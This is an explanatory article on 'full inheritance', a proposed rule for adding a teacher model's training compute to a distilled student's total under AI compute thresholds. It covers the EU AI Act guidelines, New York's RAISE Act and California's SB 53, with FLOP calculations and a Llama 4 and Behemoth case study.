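# Full inheritance of teacher training compute by distilled AI models

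## What does it mean for a student model to carry its teacher's training compute?

Full inheritance is a proposed rule for counting the computation behind an AI model. It applies to distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer who distills can get a capable model from a small training run because much of the computation was already done to train the teacher. Full inheritance adds the teacher's entire training compute to the student's own, however small the student's training run.

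### Training compute and the thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where adding one to the exponent multiplies the total by ten.

For a language model, two numbers are nearly enough for an estimate. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments into which software cuts the text. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so this "forward pass" costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a "backward pass", which works out how to change each parameter so that the next prediction improves. That costs about twice as much, another 4 FLOP per parameter. Hence:

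- running a model ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens
- training a model ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares the training formula with a more detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed calculation's 4.06 × 10^25. Most of what the formula leaves out is the compute for attention, which relates tokens to one another and takes more compute as the text gets longer. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, the formula counts only the active parameters.

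A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models. That difference hardly matters for distillation, because the rival ways of counting a student's compute differ by more than a factor of ten.

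A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or guideline applies extra duties to a model's provider (the organisation that develops it and places it on the market) or presumes that the model is highly capable. It works as a first filter, because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. Three thresholds matter for distilled models:

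- **10^23 FLOP.** The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this as the indicative line for a "general-purpose" model, provided that the model can generate language, or images or video from text.
- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this line the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft.
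- **10^26 FLOP.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use this figure, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) sets out in a comparison of the two state laws.

### How distillation works

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes distillation as a newer, smaller model learning from an older, larger one, and traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues. Developers distill models in several ways, and the method affects what compute there is to count.

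The classic method matches probabilities. A language model does not directly output a word. It computes a score, or "logit", for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for what comes next. To distill, the developer feeds a passage of training text to the teacher and records these probabilities at each position. The student processes the same passage and produces its own. A loss function then measures how far apart the two sets are, commonly as

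loss = Σ p_teacher(v) × log( p_teacher(v) / p_student(v) ),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two distributions agree. The developer adjusts the student's parameters to shrink it, leaves the teacher's parameters alone, and moves on to the next passage.

A teacher's predictions give the student more information than the text alone, which shows only the token that came next. Suppose the text reads "the doctor picked up the" and the next token is "phone". Ordinary training rewards the student only for predicting "phone". A teacher might assign 40% probability to "phone", 30% to "chart" and almost none to "Tuesday", and the student gets all of that from a single position in the text. Meta trained the small and mid-sized models in its Llama 4 family this way, distilling them from a larger model called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI, a research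 group that tracks AI trends.

Another method uses text that the teacher wrote. The developer gives the teacher a set of prompts, collects its answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction, without using the teacher's probabilities. This requires much less access than matching probabilities, which takes either the teacher's weights (its trained parameters) or a service that reveals the probabilities. Anyone with an account can collect text from a chatbot. The volume of text can still be large. According to Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 with the stronger GPT-4o took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget.

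The term "distillation" has no settled definition. Epoch AI uses it only for matching logits and classes teacher-written text as synthetic data. New York's legislature defined the term more broadly in the original RAISE Act. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) summarizes the act's definition of knowledge distillation as covering the training of a smaller model with a larger model "or its output". The broader definition is the useful one for full inheritance, because a rule limited to logits would exclude every student whose developer had only the teacher's text.

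Developers can combine pruning with distillation. The developer first deletes parts of a large trained model, such as whole layers or the neurons that contribute least to its output. This leaves a smaller and noticeably worse model, which the developer then trains by distillation to recover the lost performance, using the original, uncut model as teacher. This usually takes far less text than training from scratch, because the student starts with a subset of the teacher's parameters.

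A pruned student is linked to its teacher through both weights and outputs, which complicates the accounting because a regulator can treat the two links differently. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, for instance, developers count the compute used to train weights they reuse but need not count the compute used to train a parent model they distill from.

### What there is to count

Epoch AI separates the compute behind a distilled model into the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's generation of logits. People often conflate these when they argue about distillation, which makes the full-inheritance rule hard to assess.

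The student's own run is the familiar quantity, 6 × student parameters × training tokens. It covers every operation that directly updates the student.

Generation compute is the compute the teacher uses to produce the outputs the student trains on. The teacher runs only forward passes, so generation compute equals 2 × teacher parameters × tokens processed. When the teacher writes the training text, the tokens processed include answers the developer later discards. If the teacher writes 100 answers and the developer keeps 10, all 100 count toward generation compute.

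The teacher's training compute is all the compute used to make the teacher. Unlike the compute for the student's run and for generating its training text, it does not depend on the student. Doubling the student's training text doubles those two amounts, but the teacher's training compute does not change. For a frozen teacher that only runs forward, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the teacher's inference compute but not its training compute.

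The relative sizes follow from the formulas. If the teacher supplies probabilities for every token on which the student trains, generation compute divided by the student's own run is

(2 × teacher parameters × tokens) / (6 × student parameters × tokens) = teacher parameters / (3 × student parameters).

Generating the student's training data and training the student on it both take compute proportional to the number of tokens, so the token count cancels when the two are compared. Generation takes more compute than training the student whenever the teacher is more than three times the student's size. The teacher's own training compute equals the generation compute multiplied by three times the ratio of the teacher's training tokens to the student's.

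### Additive inheritance and status inheritance

Full inheritance comes in two versions. Additive inheritance puts all the quantities into one sum:

**inherited total = own run + generation compute + the teacher's inherited total**

The formula is recursive because its last term is itself an inherited total. If the teacher was a student of an earlier model, its total already includes that model's total, and so on back to a model with no teacher, whose inherited total is the compute used in its own training run. For a pruned student, the formula counts the teacher's total once, even though the student uses both the teacher's weights and its outputs.

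In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for something close to full inheritance. They propose that developers count all compute "upstream of the final AI system", including the training of a teacher, except for resources that were already openly available.

Under status inheritance, a student is regulated because its teacher is above the threshold, so nobody has to compute a total for the student. Pistillo and Villalobos propose this as one of two fixes for distillation. New York's original RAISE Act contained a limited form of it, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million.

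### A worked example

For example, a teacher with 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion training tokens and no teacher of its own has a training compute of 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues give the same figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

Now take a hypothetical student with 8 billion parameters, which a developer trains on 1 trillion tokens with the teacher's probabilities at every position.

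- Own run: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP
- Generation compute: 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP
- Teacher's training: 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Generating the training data takes about 17 times as much compute as the student's own training run, and training the teacher takes about 790 times as much. The same 8-billion-parameter model can have three different compute figures, depending on which of these a regulator counts.

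| What counts | FLOP | Above 10^23? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own run only | 4.8 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Own run + generation compute | 8.6 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| Additive inheritance | 3.9 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status inheritance | no total needed | Yes | Yes | No |

The student's own training run uses little compute partly because a trillion tokens is a small amount of text by recent standards. One reference model in the European Commission's guidelines has only 600 million parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. The second row is an arithmetic calculation, not an interpretation of EU law, because those guidelines count the compute used to generate training data only toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

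The student exceeds 10^25 FLOP because the teacher's training compute is added to its total. Generation compute would not easily push it over by itself. The student would have to train on about 11.7 trillion tokens with the teacher's probabilities before its own training run and the generation compute together reached 10^25 FLOP. If the teacher wrote the text instead, and the developer kept one answer in ten, a trillion tokens of kept text would take 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate, which is close to the threshold but still under it.

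The inherited total hardly depends on the scale of the distillation. Suppose the student trains on only 1 billion tokens of teacher-written text, with none of the generated text discarded. The compute for its own training run falls to 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP and the compute for generating the text to roughly 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP, each a thousandth of what it was, but the inherited total only falls from 3.9 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

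### Where the two versions part

In the example, the additive and status versions agree at every threshold because the teacher's compute alone determines the result. They can differ when the teacher is just below a threshold. If the developer of the 405-billion-parameter teacher had stopped after a quarter of the text, at 3.9 trillion tokens, the teacher's training compute would be about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the 10^25 threshold. The student would then inherit no status at that threshold. Additive inheritance, however, would add the student's own training compute and the generation compute to the teacher's, bringing the total to about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The 8-billion-parameter student would be presumed to pose systemic risk while its far larger teacher would not, which is odd but follows directly from the addition.

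Under additive inheritance, a student's total is its teacher's total plus its own compute, so the student exceeds any threshold that its teacher exceeds. At any threshold, additive inheritance therefore captures every model that status inheritance captures, and sometimes more.

Other rules may also use the total compute assigned to a student under additive inheritance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines explains that a firm that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself when the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. One-third of the example student's own run is 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. One-third of its inherited total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 270 times the compute of the student's original run. If the inherited total became the baseline for that test, an outside firm could retrain the student many times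 over without becoming its provider. A legislature that chose additive inheritance would therefore need to record the compute of the student's own run separately.

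## Why would a regulator count the teacher's compute?

A compute threshold is useful only while compute tracks capability, which it roughly does for models trained from scratch. Researchers have measured "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its training compute, data and parameters. A regulator can use these laws to guess from a compute budget whether a model will be powerful enough to deserve attention.

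Distillation weakens the link between training compute and capability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, describes the technique as a way to move capability from large teachers into small students "with minimal performance loss". If that is even roughly right, a student's own training compute is a poor guide to what it can do, and a capable student can fall below the compute threshold.

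### The loophole

In their legal argument, Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a model that is at least as capable as the one it learned from and stays below the compute threshold, but would have crossed it if trained from scratch. They use "adjusted compute" to mean the compute the developer would have needed to reach the same performance without reusing an earlier model. For a model trained from scratch, adjusted and actual compute are the same. For a distilled model, adjusted compute can be much higher, and a threshold based only on the student's training run doesn't account for the difference.

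Suppose a developer has a model below the threshold and wants a better one, but training a bigger model would exceed the threshold and trigger the extra duties. Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways around this. The developer can use the existing model as a teacher and train a better model in a run that stays under the threshold. Or it can train what they call an "incognito" teacher, which is well above the threshold and never launched, and sell only a student whose own training run is below the threshold.

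Distilling a teacher that is itself below the threshold is hard to call a loophole, because the developer gets a cheaper version of a model that the law already left alone. Pistillo and Villalobos say that a distilled student ends up with about the same capabilities as its teacher. They discuss distillation together with "kickstarting" and "reincarnation", two techniques from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Those two techniques let a new agent start with help from an old one, and the new agent can end up better.

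The case for counting the teacher's compute is much stronger when the teacher is unreleased. The capability then comes from a run above the threshold, but the only model on sale comes from a run below it. Pistillo and Villalobos add that this way around the threshold depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they check for models that developers use only in-house.

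### Two remedies

Their first remedy is status inheritance, which would apply whether or not the developer released the teacher. Their second is to lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. They put the saving at up to about tenfold, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would become 10^24 for a distilled model, and a US threshold of 10^26 would become 10^25.

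The two remedies capture different models. In the worked example, the 8-billion-parameter student's own training run and generation compute total 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below even the lowered EU threshold. Status inheritance easily captures this student because of its 405-billion-parameter teacher. The lowered threshold would also capture some students that status inheritance misses, such as one that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP for its own training run and had a teacher trained with 5 × 10^24. Additive inheritance would capture that second student only if generating its training data took another 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

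Status inheritance also requires the regulator to know which teacher the developer used and roughly how much compute its training took, while a lowered threshold only requires knowing that the developer distilled. This gives the lowered threshold an advantage when the teacher is unreleased, because the regulator may not know about the teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos thought either remedy would be manageable, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. But those counts leave out the many more organisations that could distill from a large model without training one themselves. They concede this in a footnote, citing Orca, which a team of six distilled from OpenAI's models.

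### The evidence for a tenfold saving

The tenfold figure comes from results that other researchers had published for other purposes. Pistillo and Villalobos cite these:

| Case | What the figure measures | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLLM experiments | Compute to match an undistilled model | 60% (2.5×) |
| Orca, against ChatGPT | Training compute | 10× |
| MiniMA, a student of LLaMA2-7B | Training compute | 50× |
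| TinyBERT, against BERT | Model size | 7.5× |
| DistilBERT, against BERT | Model size | 40% (about 1.7×) |
| Kickstarted agents | Training steps | about 9.6× |
| Reincarnated agents | Compute to match the earlier agent | 10–15× |
| Reincarnated agents | Compute to surpass the earlier agent | 2–5× |

From this they reason that if reused models can be about ten times smaller than their teachers, developers can use up to about ten times less compute. This doesn't always follow, because training compute depends on tokens as well as parameters. A student with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training text takes as much compute to train as its teacher. DistilBERT has 40% fewer parameters than BERT, but Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3% of BERT's. A regulator using DistilBERT as a guide would divide the threshold by 1.7 based on parameters, or by 33 based on compute.

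The comparisons also have different baselines. To adjust a threshold, a regulator needs to know how much compute an *undistilled* model would take to match the student. Among the language models in the table, only the MiniLLM experiments measure that. The other language-model rows compare the student with a larger model, which overstates the saving wherever the student is weaker. The reinforcement-learning results have a better baseline, but they concern agents that are very different from language models.

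The MiniLLM figure would put the EU threshold for distilled models at 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the one Pistillo and Villalobos propose. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure compute savings and that more research could produce a better estimate. For now, tenfold is a round number from the middle of a very wide range, and a legislature that wrote it into law would be guessing.

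Full inheritance avoids this problem. It adds the compute actually used to train the teacher, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate how much the student's developer saved.

### Counting what the developer spent

Casper and colleagues set out principles for counting cost and compute in a paper accepted in 2025 by a workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The first principle is to count everything a project expends, including what goes into training a teacher.

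Under this proposal, a developer need not count work done only to reduce risks to society, since otherwise extra safety work could push a model over a threshold. The developer would also itemise the compute it reports. For a distilled model, a regulator could then see the student's run, the generation compute and the teacher's training as separate entries and decide which should trigger which duty.

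They mainly criticize the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 guidance, which they describe as representing industry interests. They agree with the forum that developers may use reasonable approximations, but object that its counting method creates a "distillation loophole" by leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's total. They use the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* never mentions distillation or teachers, so the loophole is an inference from its general principles, though a reasonable one. The forum recommends treating several networks as one model only if the developer has trained them together, at least in part. Developers would report the compute of separately trained models separately. A frozen teacher and its student count as separately trained, so the student's reported compute would not include the teacher's.

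Another of the forum's principles, however, supports counting the teacher's compute. Developers may leave out the compute used for discarded versions of a model, on the grounds that information from those versions does not explicitly enter the final model. Distillation deliberately transfers information from the teacher to the student, so by the same reasoning a developer should not be able to exclude an unreleased teacher as a discarded version.

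The guidance also has influence outside the industry. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* is part of an index that scores AI developers on disclosure. Its example of a good answer on training compute is a figure measured by the forum's method.

Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind's policy team, described much the same problem in 2025. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90–99% of training compute, and a simple count worked well. Since then, distillation has become standard practice at the leading developers. Most policies still count only the student's training run, even though the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn.

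Yet they do not recommend full inheritance. They call for research into better compute metrics, evaluations of model capabilities, and rules that apply to organisations or to particular uses of AI. Their reason is that one FLOP can contribute far more to capability than another, which is a serious objection to adding up compute at all. OpenAI's o1 received extra training in reasoning that probably took less than 10% of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, its likely base model. That training, together with more computation per answer, raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 48% to 77%. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

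Additive inheritance ignores such differences. It counts a FLOP from the teacher's pre-training the same as a FLOP from the student's own run, although nobody knows how many student FLOPs a teacher FLOP is equivalent to. The inherited total is therefore a poor measure of capability. But a crude sum may be good enough for the more modest use of compute metrics that Epoch AI and its co-authors suggest, which is to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

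### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta's Llama 4 family is a documented case of students that reached the public while their teacher did not. In April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits their quality to distillation from Behemoth, which was still in training. Using the token counts in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page with the details of both models, the standard formula gives:

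| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Own run (FLOP) | Own run + Behemoth's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10^25 | – |

Both students used less than 10^25 FLOP in their own training runs, but adding Behemoth's training brings each to more than five times that amount. Behemoth's token count is an assumption, because Meta reported a data mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens without specifying how much of it Behemoth processed. This assumption hardly affects whether the students' totals exceed 10^25 FLOP, since Behemoth alone would have passed that level after about 5.8 trillion tokens.

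An estimate from GPU hours also puts both students below the threshold. Meta reported 5 million GPU hours for Scout and 2.38 million for Maverick. If each GPU ran at the 390 trillion operations per second Meta reported for Behemoth's training, the totals are 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP for Scout and 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Maverick.

Maverick also outperforms some models above the threshold. It scored 69.8% on the same kind of graduate-level science questions, against 49.0% for Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 17 times as much compute to train. On a harder version of a standard general-knowledge test, Maverick scored 80.5% and Llama 3.1 405B scored 73.4%. These are Meta's own results, and Fortune (2026) later described Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud". Still, the EU presumes systemic risk at Llama 3.1 405B's level of training compute but not at Maverick's.

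It is unclear how much of this is due to Behemoth, because Meta reported "substantial quality improvements" from distillation but gave no scores for a Maverick trained without it. Maverick also had a newer architecture, newer data and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, all of which can make a model better for the same compute and which inheritance rules don't address.

Maverick's training also makes the teacher's compute harder to count. Meta "codistilled" Maverick, which means it learned from Behemoth while Behemoth was still in training. For most of the training text, Behemoth's forward passes were steps in its own training and also produced the probabilities that Maverick learned to match. If Meta had run those passes separately for all 22 trillion tokens, generation compute would have been about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to take Maverick over the EU threshold without inheriting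 any of Behemoth's training compute, if a regulator counts probabilities as generated data. With codistillation, the regulator has to decide which model the passes should be attributed to. Adding Behemoth's full training compute to the generation compute would count most of them twice. Behemoth was also unfinished when Maverick came out, so its total training compute was not yet fixed.

Meta had planned to release Behemoth. Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers were struggling to improve the model enough and that the launch had slipped to "fall or later". By that July, according to a New York Times report summarised by Analytics India Magazine, Meta had finished training Behemoth, held it back for poor internal performance, and stopped testing it. Meta's *Llama 4* download page offers Scout and Maverick,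 but not Behemoth.

Meta's case shows that a teacher can go unreleased for ordinary commercial reasons after its students have been released. None of this suggests that Meta was avoiding regulation. It announced Behemoth publicly, and its licence withheld the Llama 4 models from developers based in the EU anyway. A rule that required proof of intent to evade would not cover such a case.

### If the unreleased teacher is itself regulated

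The loophole would be narrower if the law applied to Behemoth directly. It is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act does, because the Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the market. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned's article for the law firm Fenwick, describes the same manoeuvre that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, with a teacher that the company never markets or uses in the EU.

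*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) offers two arguments for covering models that stay in-house. The first is that "placing on the market" can be read broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. The second, which the paper presents as more persuasive, is that companies usually build their internal models into internal AI systems, and once such a system is in service, the model inside it should count as placed on the market. The second argument fits a model that writes code for a company's engineers, but it fits a pure teacher less well, because a model that only produces probabilities for a training run may never be part of any working system.

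California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models internally, so it covers a teacher trained with more than 10^26 FLOP even if the teacher is never released. Behemoth used about half that much compute, so the law would not have covered it.

Even if the law covered every such teacher, the public would be using the student. The regulator would know that the capability existed, and the developer would have to test the teacher and guard it against theft. If a student is no more capable than its teacher, those tests would also give an upper limit for what the student can do. But an unreleased teacher has no outside users, so a duty to report serious incidents in public use would have no incidents to cover, and safeguards built around the teacher do not automatically carry over to a separate set of weights.

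The EU could also cover a strong student without counting anyone's compute. Harned points out that under Article 51(1)(a) of the Act, regulators can use benchmarks and other technical tools, as well as compute, to classify a model as high-impact. But the regulator has to wait for a finished model to test.

A regulator still has a reason to count the teacher's compute when the teacher is already on the market. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as "distilled from Muse". A copy of its model card, in Hugging Face's *Optime-30B* (2026), names the teacher as Muse Spark, a closed-weight model that Meta launched that April. Muse Glimmer would need at least 55 trillion training tokens for its own run to reach 10^25 FLOP, well above Scout's 40 trillion. Whatever duties apply to Muse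 Spark, Meta can still change or withdraw that model, but it cannot recall the copies of Muse Glimmer that people have downloaded.

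## Which laws and guidelines have adopted the rule, and which have dropped it?

New York's legislature passed a limited form of full inheritance in 2025, and the state repealed it in March 2026. The European Commission consulted on how to count compute in spring 2025, and in July it told providers they could leave out the teacher's training compute. Both still count a model's earlier compute when a developer reuses its weights, such as by pruning it, but not when a developer trains new weights on its outputs.

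### The EU's draft

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what to include. Distillation is not among them, so the Commission had to decide how to treat a teacher model's compute.

The Commission's first attempt came in April 2025 from its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed counting the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Casper and colleagues cite the draft as support for counting teacher models too, but this is an inference, because its section on cumulative compute doesn't mention distillation or teachers.

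The AI Office's wording could support either counting a teacher's compute or leaving it out. The office wanted to count activities "directly feeding into the training of the model", which might describe training a teacher. It also wanted to exclude activities "carried out prior to the large pre-training run", and developers normally finish the teacher before starting on the student. A codistilled teacher such as Behemoth would have been harder to exclude on that ground, because it was still being trained alongside Maverick.

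The draft was much clearer about reused weights. If a developer built a model by combining smaller ones or starting from existing parameters, the original models' training compute would count.

For companies that modify someone else's model, the AI Office proposed tests that resemble both versions of full inheritance:

- If the original was below 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would add the original's compute to its own, and the systemic-risk duties would apply if the sum passed 10^25. This is additive inheritance, with the condition that the modifier knew the original's total or could reasonably be expected to know it.
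- If the original was already above 10^25 FLOP, the duties would apply once the modification itself used more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is status inheritance with a minimum size.

But the AI Office wrote these tests for modified models, and a student trained from newly initialized weights is not clearly a modification of its teacher.

The draft also set the general-purpose threshold at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final 10^23. It would have covered the 8-billion-parameter student in the worked example even without inherited compute, because the student's own training run used 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the threshold because several of its reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the Act should cover.

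### The July 2025 guidelines

In its final guidelines, the European Commission starts from a broad rule, asking providers to "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Taken alone, this rule would cover the compute used to train the teacher.

The Commission then lists compute that providers need not include, such as compute "used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". It gives no reason for this exemption. The list also exempts the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, so the Commission seems to have treated teachers as one of several kinds of helper model.

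The exemption isn't necessarily permanent. The Commission warns that the list may change as technology evolves. The guidelines are also the Commission's own reading of the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively. A later Commission could therefore try to count teachers' training compute again by revising the guidelines, without an amendment to the Act.

Two other provisions determine what a student's developer must count toward 10^25 FLOP. The first requires the developer to count the forward passes that generated its training data, including those behind discarded answers, unless the data are publicly accessible. The Commission does not specify whether a teacher's probabilities are "synthetic data", but the broad rule favours counting the passes that produce them, because they contribute to the student's capabilities as directly as passes that produce text.

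The second provision requires developers who merge existing weights, or use them to initialise a new model, to include the compute that trained those weights.

These provisions give very different totals for the same 8-billion-parameter student distilled from a 405-billion-parameter teacher. Each row below assumes a trillion tokens of training text, and the first and last also assume that the teacher's probabilities count as generated data.

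| How the developer uses the teacher | Compute counted toward 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| Probabilities, with fresh student weights | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Private text, keeping one answer in ten | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| The same text, but publicly accessible | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Probabilities, with student weights pruned from the teacher | 3.9 × 10^25 |

The highest total is about 800 times the lowest, and only the pruned student exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can stay below that threshold by starting from random weights, but the training run will be longer.

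The exemption in the third row looks like a design mistake. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other data on the internet. That makes sense for a developer who scraped the text without knowing its origin, but the exemption as written also covers one who generated the text, knows exactly how much compute that took, and then put it online.

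Excluding the teacher's training affects only the compute-based presumption. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A model below 10^23 FLOP still counts as a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a well-distilled small student is a good candidate for that exception. Both routes require someone to assess the individual model.

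### Whether a student is the same model as its teacher

A provider could still conclude from the guidelines that distilled variants inherit the original's compute, because the Commission defines a model broadly. Section 2.2 mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. To address this, the Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, and whatever the same provider later develops downstream of that run belongs to the same model "rather than giving rise to new models".

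On this definition, a distilled variant could count as a late stage of its teacher's lifecycle. If the teacher is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk would then extend to the variant, without a separate count of the variant's compute. The variant would in effect inherit the teacher's status, although the Commission never describes it that way.

The Commission's guidelines do not add a parent model's training compute to that of every distilled variant. The exemption for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently foresaw that a teacher and student might count as one model and still excluded the parent's training compute. The claim that some variants inherit the parent's *status* is defensible.

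It is less clear how many variants the definition covers. A student pruned from the teacher and then distilled by the same provider fits well, because its weights came from the teacher's pre-training run. Maverick fits badly, because Meta trained it on 22 trillion tokens. That easily matches the Commission's description of a large pre-training run, so Maverick would probably start its own lifecycle. A student that another company trains on a chatbot's answers does not fit at all, because the definition only covers work by the provider or on the provider's behalf.

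Whether the teacher and student count as one model matters most when the teacher is unreleased. If they do, releasing the student puts that model on the market, and the provider can no longer argue that the part above the compute threshold stayed in-house.

The Commission moved toward this broad definition between April and July. Under the draft, a provider's later modification of its own model produced a distinct model if it used more compute than a third of the relevant threshold. The final guidelines dropped this cut-off for a provider's own modifications, which made it easier to treat a provider's students as versions of the teacher. They also exempted the teacher's training compute.

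### Why the Commission's experts left the teacher out

The study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, gives the fullest explanation of why a regulator might count the teacher's outputs and ignore its training. Erben and colleagues propose two questions for any piece of computation:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to the model and depend on the model's current state?

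A developer counts the computation if the answer to either question is yes. The study is advice from outside experts and does not represent the Commission's position.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is the clearest example of the second question. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on that move took about 10^11, some 500 times less. A developer who counted only parameter updates would leave out nearly all the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the search, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the program that was playing at the time.

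A teacher's training fails both tests because it updates the teacher's parameters, not the student's, and does not depend on the state of a student that may not yet exist. The study therefore counts only a frozen teacher's inference. But when two models train each other, the training of both counts. This happens in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and another is trained to detect the fakes. Codistillation falls between these cases because Behemoth was not frozen while Maverick learned from it, but nothing in Meta's account suggests that Behemoth was learning from Maverick.

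The tests work less well for the teacher's outputs. The study lists distillation from a teacher's probabilities as computation to include, on the grounds that such signals are tied to the training loop and hard to reuse. But if a frozen teacher processes a fixed body of text, its probabilities do not depend on the student, so the developer could store them and use them to train a second student with the same vocabulary. The study's own questions would seem to exclude this computation. The answer changes if the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, because the teacher's computation then depends on what the student has learned so far.

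Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission's guidelines about text that the teacher writes. They would leave out the compute used to generate it, because developers can reuse the text and auditors would struggle to establish which model wrote it. They concede that the Act's recital, which the Commission followed, lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

Erben and colleagues object to counting a helper model's training compute because they think its contribution can't be measured. One of their examples is Tülu 405B, from the research institute AllenAI. A pool of outside models answered a set of prompts, GPT-4o graded the answers, and AllenAI trained Tülu to prefer the better ones. That stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with roughly 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. Erben and colleagues argue that even with complete records for every model in the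 pool, nobody could work out how much each one's training had improved the data, or convert that improvement into compute.

This is a good argument against treating an inherited total as a measure of capability. It is a weaker argument for the line they draw, because they count generation compute for a frozen teacher, and nobody can work out how much a FLOP of that improves a student either. Generation compute is different because the developer used it for this student, whereas the teacher's training may serve many students.

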